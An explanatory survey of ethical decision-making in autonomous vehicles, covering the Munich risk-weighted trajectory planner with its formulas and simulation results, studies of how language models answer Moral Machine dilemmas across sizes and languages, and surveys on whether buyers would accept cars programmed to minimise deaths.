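A car that minimises total risk takes path A, while one that gives priority to whoever is worst off takes path B, because nobody on that path has an expected harm above 0.05.

Now suppose the public wants harm to a cyclist to count k times as much as the same harm to a passenger. The totals become 0.01 + 0.08k for path A and 0.05 + 0.05k for path B, so B has the lower total when k exceeds 4/3. The same car would take path A in a country with a weight of 1.2 and path B in a country with a weight of 1.5.

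The Moral Machine data do not give a value for k, because participants were never asked how much risk to one person they would accept to reduce another person's risk. A planner needs people's answers to questions about risk, like the ones Krügel and Uhl collected in their surveys of drivers and passengers.

### How one planner estimates risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that weighs the risks to everyone the car's sensors detect (*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022; published in a journal in 2023). The planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each poses to every road user, and picks the path with the best score. The car follows that path for a tenth of a second, and then the planner starts again.

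The planner uses a neural network to predict where each road user will go. The network gives a most likely route and a bell-shaped spread of other positions around it. The planner uses these to estimate the probability of a collision, meaning the chance that the road user and the car will be in the same place at the same time.

The severity of a collision depends mainly on how abruptly it changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

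Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m_A and m_B are their masses, v_A and v_B their speeds, and α the angle between their directions. If a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a stationary cyclist at 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The planner converts this change into harm with

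H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

where c_area depends on which part of the vehicle the collision hits. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from American crash records, so that H matches the probability of a serious injury. They did this separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The model ignores damage to property. It also ignores age and gender, which ethics committees and the law in many countries rule out as grounds for such decisions.

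A path's risk to a road user is the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along the path. Adding the values from successive moments would count the same possible collision many times.

### Five principles in one cost function

Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles in the cost of a path's risks:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The w's are weights that somebody must choose. J_B represents least total risk and is the average risk over all road users, which in the example is 0.045 for path A and 0.050 for path B. J_E represents equal treatment and is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which is 0.07 for path A and zero for path B.

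J_M represents priority for the worst-off. It is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Unlike the version in the example, it ignores how likely that harm is. Suppose the cyclist would suffer a harm of 0.8 in a collision on either path, while the passenger on path B has a 5% chance of hitting a truck and suffering a harm of 1.0. The expected harms can be the same as in the table, but the greatest possible harm is 0.8 on path A and 1.0 on path B, so this version of the principle favours path A.

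J_R represents responsibility and reduces the influence of a road user's risk by a share r, between 0 and just under 1, if that person is responsible for the danger. If a cyclist has run a red light and r is 0.5, the cyclist's risk counts half as much in the total. A public preference for sparing people who cross legally could enter the planner through J_R. To decide who is responsible, the planner calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. A collision outside that area counts as that road user's responsibility. Cars and trucks always have a small r because their mass and speed endanger others.

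The researchers never let r reach 1, since the car would then disregard the responsible person's share of the total risk. They leave the values of r to future research. They also accept that software may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian who runs into the road from one who is running for their life.

The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, is a limit rather than a term in the planner's cost function. The planner sorts paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the risk limit, and valid. If there are valid paths, it adds the costs of delay and discomfort to the cost of risk and picks the path with the lowest total. If there are none, it considers only risk.

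Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows what the risk limit does when a car is stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the risk, and the car overtakes. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter, although nobody programmed a rule about overtaking. The limit works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. A planner that looks one second ahead instead of two may start a manoeuvre before it can detect the danger.

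### From survey answers to driving

Geisslinger's thesis also connects a survey directly to the planner. People taking the survey online compared two ways of distributing risk between two strangers. In one question, the first option gave person A an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and person B no risk. The second option gave A a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and B a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0, the greatest possible.

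Both options have a total risk of 0.48, so minimising total risk does not favour either. The difference in risk between the two people is 0.48 in the first option and 0.08 in the second, while the greatest harm is 0.6 in the first and 1.0 in the second. Somebody who picks the first option accepts a difference in risk that is 0.40 larger to make the greatest harm 0.40 smaller. In the model, this means that w_M is larger than w_E. Each of the nine answers rules out some combinations of weights in this way, and a program then finds the weights that best fit the answers.

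After excluding people who answered a question in under two seconds, Geisslinger had 247 participants, of whom about 80% were men and most were German. The average weights were 53.5% for least total risk, 34.7% for priority for the worst-off and 11.7% for equal treatment. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights reproduced all nine answers, whereas this would be possible for only about 7% of people answering at random. But participants disagreed widely, and Geisslinger calls the averages a compromise rather than a consensus.

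The averages may not mean the same thing on the road as in the survey. The survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, which put the three terms on a similar scale. On the road, probabilities are tiny, so the two terms that include them are close to zero, while J_M stays as large as it was. Even in the example of the two paths, if γ is 1, J_M contributes about 0.28 of path A's total cost of 0.31. A larger γ shrinks J_M, because harm is usually below 1. An engineer's choice of γ could therefore affect the car's driving more than what the public said about the weights.

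### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting its principles equally. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard planner that does not consider risk. The ethical planner moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. The researchers did not test the responsibility principle, because the other road users in the simulation never react to the car.

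Geisslinger's thesis repeated the comparison with the survey's average weights and also tested three of the principles alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions, where 1 is the greatest harm a person can suffer. The figures for people in other vehicles come from subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the harm to everyone outside the car.

| Planner | The car itself | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
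|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all made the largest difference, since even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half as much harm as the standard one. Replacing the selfish planner with the one using survey weights reduced total harm by only 2%, but it cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Harm to the car's own passengers increased, and harm to people in other vehicles seems to have increased more. That may be because a selfish car avoids other vehicles to protect its own passengers, which also protects the people in those vehicles. The totals come from a small number of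 accidents, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

A planner that used only the principle of priority for the worst-off caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did, probably because the principle doesn't account for how likely each harm is. Survey participants nevertheless gave it about a third of the total weight. They judged one pair of options at a time and never saw the principle's effects over thousands of trips.

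Adding a risk limit reduced total harm more than replacing the selfish planner had. A limit of one in 100,000 lowered it from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of one in a million lowered it only to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that the stricter limit did worse because of the simulation, where other drivers run into a car that slows down or stops.

The scenarios were also much more dangerous than ordinary traffic. Many were designed to be difficult, and the winning programs in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% to 50% of the scenarios. The weights can change who gets hurt in a simulation, but these results can't be used to predict how many people a real fleet would injure.

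### Criticism, successors and road tests

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) replies to the Munich planner. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objection in the debate as that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these may directly oppose each other. The principles do conflict in the case of the two paths above, where least total risk and equal treatment favour different paths. Geisslinger and colleagues would reply that they included several principles because no single one is adequate, and that the weights settle the conflict. The moral question then becomes how to choose the weights, and public preferences could help with that choice.

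Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner calculates risk only from the car's own point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict both vehicles' paths accurately, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. The manoeuvre is then riskier from the other driver's position than from the car's. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the planner ignores differences in severity, which seems wrong because its harm formula gives the cyclist a much larger change of speed than the car.

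One planner estimates each collision risk twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once using the other road user's uncertainty about the car. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that minimised the average of the two estimates accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself than a car that minimised only the first, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third car, which used only the second estimate, produced the highest overall risk of the three because it took on so much risk itself.

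The second car was not always more cautious. It merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, while a real car would have to estimate what each driver had noticed.

Other papers reuse or develop parts of the Munich planner. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) improves the network that predicts other road users' movements. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the terms for total risk and equal treatment to train a driving program by trial and error. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, also from TUM, develops the risk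 limit by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

Road tests have been slower to follow. TUM announced in *Autonomous driving* (2023) that it would test the software on the street with EDGAR, its research vehicle. Geisslinger's thesis, accepted in April 2024, still describes putting the risk functions on EDGAR as future work. For *AutoE2E* (2026), TUM used about 27,000 samples from EDGAR to train a different kind of driving program, a neural network. In a preliminary result, the network predicted the vehicle's position over the next three seconds with an average error of 0.43 metres. This error measures how well the network imitates recorded driving and doesn't show whether it distributes risk fairly.

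### Claims of different strength

Ethical valence theory, which Evans and colleagues published in 2020, bases the car's decisions on people's claims to be kept safe instead of on a total. Every road user has such a claim, but some claims are stronger than others, and the car tries to satisfy them as well as it can. The theory allows different moral views about what makes a claim strong.

In the example of the two paths, the passenger can object to path B because it raises her expected harm by 0.04. The cyclist can object to path A because it raises his by 0.03. If their claims are equally strong, the passenger has the stronger objection and the car takes path A. If the cyclist's claim is k times as strong, the car takes path B when 0.03k exceeds 0.04, which means k must exceed 4/3, the same threshold as before.

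The two approaches can differ when more people are involved. If three passengers would each suffer 0.04 more harm on path B, a planner that adds up risks would protect the cyclist only if k exceeded 4. A car that compared objections one person at a time would still use a threshold of 4/3, because no single passenger has a stronger objection than before. Designers who compare objections must therefore decide whether many weak ones can outweigh one strong one. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to save more lives, which suggests that most people would want the number of people affected to count, at least when deaths are certain.

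### Learning from human feedback

A car could also learn a policy directly from people's reactions, without anyone writing down a principle. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to score higher. Their program takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

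In one study, researchers wrote 200 scenarios and described each one to a program as a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. Human raters saw pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. A Bradley-Terry model learned to predict these judgements. Its predictions made up 70% of the program's score, and fixed safety rules made up the other 30%.

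Mbrice and colleagues then checked how often the program chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. It did so in 17 of the 40 scenarios they had kept for testing (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained the program on a score they designed themselves, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most pedestrians, and that the program faithfully learned this preference.

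Their results do not support such a strong conclusion. Swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, but the program trained on feedback never swerved left. A preference for self-sacrifice or for doing nothing would not explain why it swerved right but never left. A fault in training is a simpler explanation, and Mbrice and colleagues report that the model of the raters' judgements overfitted to noise. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

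The feedback came from only two raters, both from a college population, so even a perfectly trained program would have learned only those two people's preferences. A second version of the program had to learn to always stay on course. It did, but this shows only that it could learn to give the same answer every time. Neither version drove a car, even in a simulator.

When the Munich planner makes a strange choice, an engineer can trace it to one of the planner's terms. If this program made a strange choice, nobody could say for certain whether it had learned a moral preference or a mistake.

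### Engineering obstacles

A car can act on preferences about particular kinds of people only if it can recognise those people. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are ahead. Children are also harder to detect because they are small, and a network trained on few pictures of a group will recognise its members less well. A car could therefore treat groups unequally even if its planner gives everyone the same weight.

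The effect of a weight also depends on how sure the car is about whom it has detected. Suppose the law allowed a weight of 1.5 for children and 1 for adults, and the cyclist in the example might be either. If the car estimates a 60% chance that the cyclist is a child, the expected weight is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3, and the car takes path A. If the estimate rises to 70%, the expected weight is 1.35, just over the threshold of 4/3, and the car takes path B. The light or the cyclist's clothing can therefore change the car's choice by changing its estimate, even though the public's preferences and the danger are the same.

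Errors in estimating harm affect a car's driving in the same way as moral weights. A harm model that overstates cyclists' injuries by half makes a car drive as if the public had given cyclists a weight of 1.5. Weights of 1.2 and 1.5 will therefore produce reliably different driving only if the errors in the harm estimates are smaller than the difference between the weights. Geisslinger admits several weaknesses in this part of his planner. The planner accounts for uncertainty about where others will go, but not about what the sensors have detected. Its bell-shaped predictions also assign some probability to places off the road where no car could be, so it underestimates the chance of collisions on the road.

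Geisslinger's prototype is also too slow when run on one core of a laptop processor. It takes about 2.7 milliseconds per path, including 1.6 to assess risk and responsibility. Comparing 100 paths would take 270 milliseconds, plus about 107 to predict other people's movements, but the car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Faster code that assesses many paths at once should make it fast enough. Almost all of the extra time goes into estimating the risks rather than weighing them by ethical principles.

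Some driving programs have no cost function, which is a more fundamental obstacle. An end-to-end network such as *AutoE2E* turns sensor data directly into a path and learns mainly by imitating recorded driving. It contains no number for the cyclist's risk that a regulator could multiply by 1.5. It may still have learned to favour its own passengers if the drivers it imitates favoured theirs. *AutoE2E*'s average error of 0.43 metres is larger than the 10-centimetre shift in the bicycle-lane example, so a standard accuracy score could easily miss a change in who bears the risk.

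One solution would be to have a network propose several paths and an explicit planner choose between them. *Lab2Car* (2024) describes a related system in which conventional software corrects the path that an experimental planner suggests. In private track tests with one set of corrections, a learned planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead, and the safety driver had to take over twice. It stopped safely after the researchers added a constraint to stay behind that vehicle. They tested a simpler search-based planner on the Las Vegas Strip but kept the learned planner off public roads. An explicit layer can correct some errors, but it can choose a fair path only if the network proposes one.

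Even a finished system would be hard to test. Suppose one setting injures 10 cyclists per 100 million kilometres and another injures 11. By ordinary statistical standards, a regulator would need more than 16 billion kilometres of driving with each setting to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. Over that distance, each setting would injure well over 1,000 cyclists. Watching individual trips would not help much either, because Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish planners usually chose almost the same path.

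He suggests that manufacturers either disclose how their software meets ethical requirements or show that it does so in standard test scenarios. Disclosure works only if people can interpret the software, which rules out most neural networks. Test scenarios work for any car, but some are much more informative than others. In a few of the 2,000 simulated scenarios, the principles favoured paths that were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds, so a regulator could see from the car's path which principle it was following.

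## Do language models weigh lives as people do?

Some robots already plan their actions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and researchers are studying such models as drivers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model makes driving decisions with guidance from Chinese philosophy. Researchers also use language models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) review that work in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* and find mixed results. GPT-3 reproduced well-known patterns from economics experiments, but later models behaved quite unlike people even in a simple game about requesting money.

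### The Moral Machine as text

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the website's pictures into text. Each scenario describes a car with failed brakes, lists who dies and who survives in each of two cases, and asks the model which case is better. Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios using the website's rules and calculated each model's nine AMCEs, the average effects of features such as age on whom it spares. To measure each model's distance from the worldwide human results, he squared the nine differences, added them up and took the square root. Awad and colleagues had measured the distance between countries in much the same way, but they standardised the effects first.

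With nine effects, a distance of 0.9 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.3 on each, or 15 percentage points in how often the model spares a group. This is a large distance, since two imaginary countries at opposite ends of the national range on all nine preferences would be only about 0.74 apart.

The first study, published in a journal in 2024, covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2. Takemoto left out a larger Llama 2 because it almost never gave a clear answer. The two GPT models' choices were closest to people's, and PaLM 2's were furthest away, partly because it slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 for its reasons, its answers often included the false claim that its choice would kill fewer people. The model may have miscounted, and an AMCE cannot distinguish that kind of mistake from a moral preference, in a model or in a person.

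*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) repeated the test with 52 models. The table compares two of them with people on four of the nine effects.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

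Many models leaned the same way as people but much more strongly. GPT-4 spared humans over pets at least 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. Takemoto suggests this is because training rewards models for confident predictions. Another reason is that the human figure averages over people who disagree, while a model is more like one respondent answering thousands of times. If 80% of people always spared the humans and 20% always spared the pets, the average effect across people would be 0.6, although each person's own effect would be 1 or −1. GPT-4 would look extreme only in comparison with the average.

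Updates did not reliably bring models closer to people's preferences, and some reversed a preference. Two early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians over passengers about 15% of the time (an effect of −0.7), while the next version did so about 85% of the time (an effect of 0.7). A manufacturer that relied on this model could have reversed this preference in its cars by installing a routine update.

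### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. They listed the two groups in both orders, which made 98,440 questions, and put these to 19 models. Newer models often refuse such questions, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer and left the model to name the group that the car should save.

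They measured six preferences as shares of choices, so their distances between models and people run from 0 to about 2.45 and aren't comparable with Takemoto's. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, came within 0.6 of people. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest away because its answers were close to all-or-nothing. For example, it spared humans over pets every time. The researchers encouraged this pattern by making every model give its most likely answer. A model with an 80% probability of choosing the humans in each dilemma would also have spared them every time.

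The language of the question affected every model. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three models whose choices were closest to people's, always spared humans over pets in most languages, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. In Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference between fit and less fit people. These groups of languages do not resemble the clusters of countries in the human data. For example, the model answered similarly in English, Finnish and Chinese, but American and Chinese visitors to the Moral Machine belong to different clusters.

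Models did not generally agree with people more closely in widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from people's preferences was 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. An earlier version of the study, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, had reported closer agreement in languages such as English and Korean, but the final results show no such general pattern.

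Some of the differences between languages may come from wording. Jin and colleagues also rephrased dilemmas five ways in 14 languages and gave them to two Llama models. In about a quarter of cases, no more than three of the five versions produced the same answer. Since rephrasing a question within one language can change a model's answer, an awkward translation can too.

A model's answers may change with the language and still not match the views of that language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini questions from two international surveys about whether acts such as taking a bribe or getting a divorce can be justified. They asked each question in the languages of each country and compared the model's answers with those of the country's people. The answers varied by language,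 but they differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's answers did. The model matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Jin and colleagues found a different pattern for crash dilemmas, so a model that represents a country well on one moral question may not do so on another.

### Larger models come closer, but slowly

In January 2026, Takemoto published results for 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each judged up to 10,000 scenarios that varied the nine factors. The distance from people fell with size according to

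D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance and S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people, because 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand, times as many parameters. Even at a trillion parameters, the fitted line is still about 0.7 away from the human results, almost as far apart as the two imaginary countries.

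Size explains only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to people's preferences, and the effect was larger among small models. Takemoto's coefficients imply that such reasoning reduces a model's distance from people by about 30% at one billion parameters but only 9% at 100 billion. The improvement in small models could be useful in a car, where large models may be too slow. After accounting for size, Takemoto found no sign that newer models were closer to people than older ones, though nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

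These results don't show that larger models make better moral decisions. Larger models also tend to have larger training budgets and more sophisticated designs, and the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates. Some of the improvement may come from reading the scenarios more accurately, since a model that miscounts, as PaLM 2 apparently did, will appear to give less weight to saving lives. Takemoto also notes that nobody has checked whether a smaller distance from human preferences produces decisions that people would consider better.

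### Whom should a robot help first?

Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci applied the Moral Machine's comparisons to robots in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, published in June 2026. They asked whom to help first instead of whom to spare. In one of their nine situations, a hotel robot can evacuate three wheelchair users or one. In others, a companion robot can comfort a child or a grandparent, and a travel kiosk can rebook a celebrity or an ordinary traveller. They tested four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for users in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. With four prompt styles, each repeated 100 times, this produced 57,600 decisions.

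Ng and Kasneci then checked whether each model's answers ranked the four countries in the same order as the Moral Machine data. For example, the preference for saving more lives is stronger in the United States than in Japan, so a model should choose the larger group more often in English than in Japanese. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of country pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if the model gives the same answers for every country.

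The overall τ was 0.086, so right pairs outnumbered wrong ones by only about 74 out of 864. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were close to zero. In about half of the combinations of model, situation, prompt and country, the model gave the same answer all 100 times.

Different models also made different choices, and a single model's choices were sometimes inconsistent. In English-language dilemmas about social status, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person first about 3% of the time, and Gemini did so 90% of the time. GPT-4o usually gave a rehabilitation session to a homeless patient rather than a chief executive, but it nearly always rebooked a celebrity before an ordinary traveller. A hospital or airport that bought a robot running one of these models would also be adopting a policy on social status, probably without knowing it.

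Telling the models which country they were in did not improve τ, and also asking them to reason step by step made it slightly negative. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to 0.319, but those examples came from the same human data that Ng and Kasneci used for scoring, so the prompt contained part of the answer. Even with the examples, the models got worse at ranking the countries on group size.

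A low τ is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem. The human data are about deaths in crashes, and people in Japan might think quite differently about whom a hotel robot should evacuate first. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that they could not test whether the national differences carry over beyond crashes. People in all four countries also favour the larger group, so a robot that always helps the larger group first matches the direction of their preference, though it ignores how strong that preference is.

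### Training a model on a moral formula

Lu and colleagues tried to give a model preferences of their own choosing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they continued its training, on 400 worked examples of a two-player game in which each player can cooperate or defect. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. Another learned a formula that economists call *homo moralis*:

u = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other player is likely to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other player did the same)

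Here κ is the weight on morality, which Lu and colleagues set at 0.5. In a simplified one-round game, suppose two cooperators get 65 each, two defectors get 25 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 90. If the other player will cooperate, the selfish version defects, because 90 is more than 65. The moral version scores cooperation at 65 and defection at 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 25 = 57.5, so it cooperates.

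Lu and colleagues then asked the models about a car that must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, although none of the training examples had involved cars. Both trained versions and the original GPT-4o always answered that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice, compared with about three quarters of people in an earlier survey. Because all three models gave the same answer, this question could not show whether the training had worked.

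Their answers did differ on which car they would buy. On a scale from 0 to 100, the moral version rated its likelihood of buying a car that saves the most lives at about 66, whether it was riding with a relative or a co-worker. The selfish version's rating was 87.5 with a co-worker but only 20 with a relative. Lu and colleagues interpret the drop as self-interest. But with a relative on board, the selfish version rated its likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers at zero, whereas a self-interested buyer should want that car. The training clearly changed the model's answers, but not always to those the formula would suggest. The formula also doesn't specify how much a pedestrian's death should count.

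### Models from late 2026

Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the tests on newer models are narrower. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) put Claude Sonnet 5.5 in charge of a fictional country that could save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. In 32 attempts per nationality, the model never struck when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck 13 times when they were French and 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. This is a single scenario, but chance cannot explain the difference between 0 and 27. The Moral Machine never varied nationality, so a model could match all nine human effects and still have this bias.

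A decision model is a new type of program that outputs a choice with a probability attached instead of writing text. According to *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026), these models can be dozens of times faster and cheaper than a language model, which would make them attractive for cars. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) tested six decision models and found that all six rated violence for a greater good as worse if the victim was a woman. The average ratings differed in that direction in all 120 combinations of model, act and stakes, though some differences were tiny.

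### The trouble with matching the average

A smaller distance from people is not always better. Suppose a model matches the human results exactly on six preferences but ignores social status, gender and fitness. The human effects for those three are about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so the model's distance is √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.37. A model that also copied all three biases would have a distance of zero. Yet most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore gender and status when the survey offered that option, so a model that does what people say they want on those two features ends up with a larger distance.

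A model that matched the average would also copy people's mistakes. Some visitors to the Moral Machine probably spared the smaller group only because they misread the pictures, and a model with the same AMCE would have to spare that group as often as people did. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a description of what people chose, not as a guide to how machines should act.

An average also hides disagreement, which matters if a model is to stand in for survey respondents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked 25 people and ten leading models which of two people was morally better, given two things that each had done. In each of five comparisons that divided the human participants, all ten models favoured the same person. Asking several models instead of one would therefore not have revealed the disagreement. Fetzer (2026),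 in *Who gets the kidney?*, reports that models choosing between kidney patients also show little of the indecision that people express. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns that training models towards a single correct answer could suppress differences between cultures and relationships that belong in moral reasoning.

A model trained on people's moral choices may predict them better than a general-purpose language model does. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six general-purpose language models correctly predicted between 40% and 71% of Moral Machine choices, while the small transformer that Goel and colleagues trained only on human answers reached 77% on its own selection of scenarios. The six models could also pass a dilemma to a human, and did so 68% to 100% of the time. That could work for a hospital allocating kidneys, but not for a car whose brakes have failed,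 because there would be no time to consult anyone.

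## Would buyers, manufacturers and lawmakers accept such a car?

A rule that most people think is right will save nobody if they refuse to buy the cars that follow it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed 1,928 Americans in six online studies. They found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but did not want to own one. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and were paid 25 cents each.

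### Cars for other people

In the first study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), their median rating for the most moral programming was 85, but the median for how they expected real cars to be programmed was 70. The second study varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval was strong once the car could save about five.

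The third study asked 259 people to imagine riding with a companion, such as a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. Their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of programming. A car that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people, but 33 as a car to buy.

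Participants also disliked the usual remedy, a law that makes every car follow the same rule, much as some governments require childhood vaccination. In the fifth study, average agreement with legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, including one where the software saved ten lives. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government did not regulate its programming and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths.

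These questions made people picture their own deaths, which probably exaggerates how much the programming would affect a real purchase. A car that minimises deaths would hardly ever kill its passenger, and a buyer would also consider its price and overall crash record. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that they measured opinions when public discussion of the issue was just beginning, and that those opinions might change.

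### Why this is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if no one had. The table gives invented figures for one person's yearly risk of dying on the road, in deaths per million. It assumes that everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian.

| | Other cars save the most lives | Other cars protect their passengers |
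|---|---|---|
| My car saves the most lives | 10 | 15 |
| My car protects me | 9 | 14 |

A self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by 1 in either column, so a person who cares only about surviving will buy one. But if everybody buys one, everybody's risk is 14 instead of 10, because each person loses more as a pedestrian than they gain as a passenger. A law could bring it back to 10.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that this solution could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Self-driving cars might prevent up to 90% of crashes, but if a law puts buyers off, more people will keep driving themselves.

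### Letting owners choose

In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that passengers could set. Its settings range from putting other people's lives first to putting the passengers' lives first, and the middle setting treats everyone alike. In the earlier example of two paths past a cyclist, the passenger would in effect be choosing k, the weight on harm to the cyclist relative to harm to the passenger. The middle setting makes k equal to 1, so the car takes path A, which is riskier for the cyclist. It takes path B only if the passenger sets k above 4/3.

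Part of their argument is legal. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to escape an immediate threat to their own lives. A driver may be able to use this defence, but a programmer who made the choice months earlier was never in danger. A knob leaves the decision to the person whose life is at stake. Millar's argument against paternalism by design leads to much the same arrangement.

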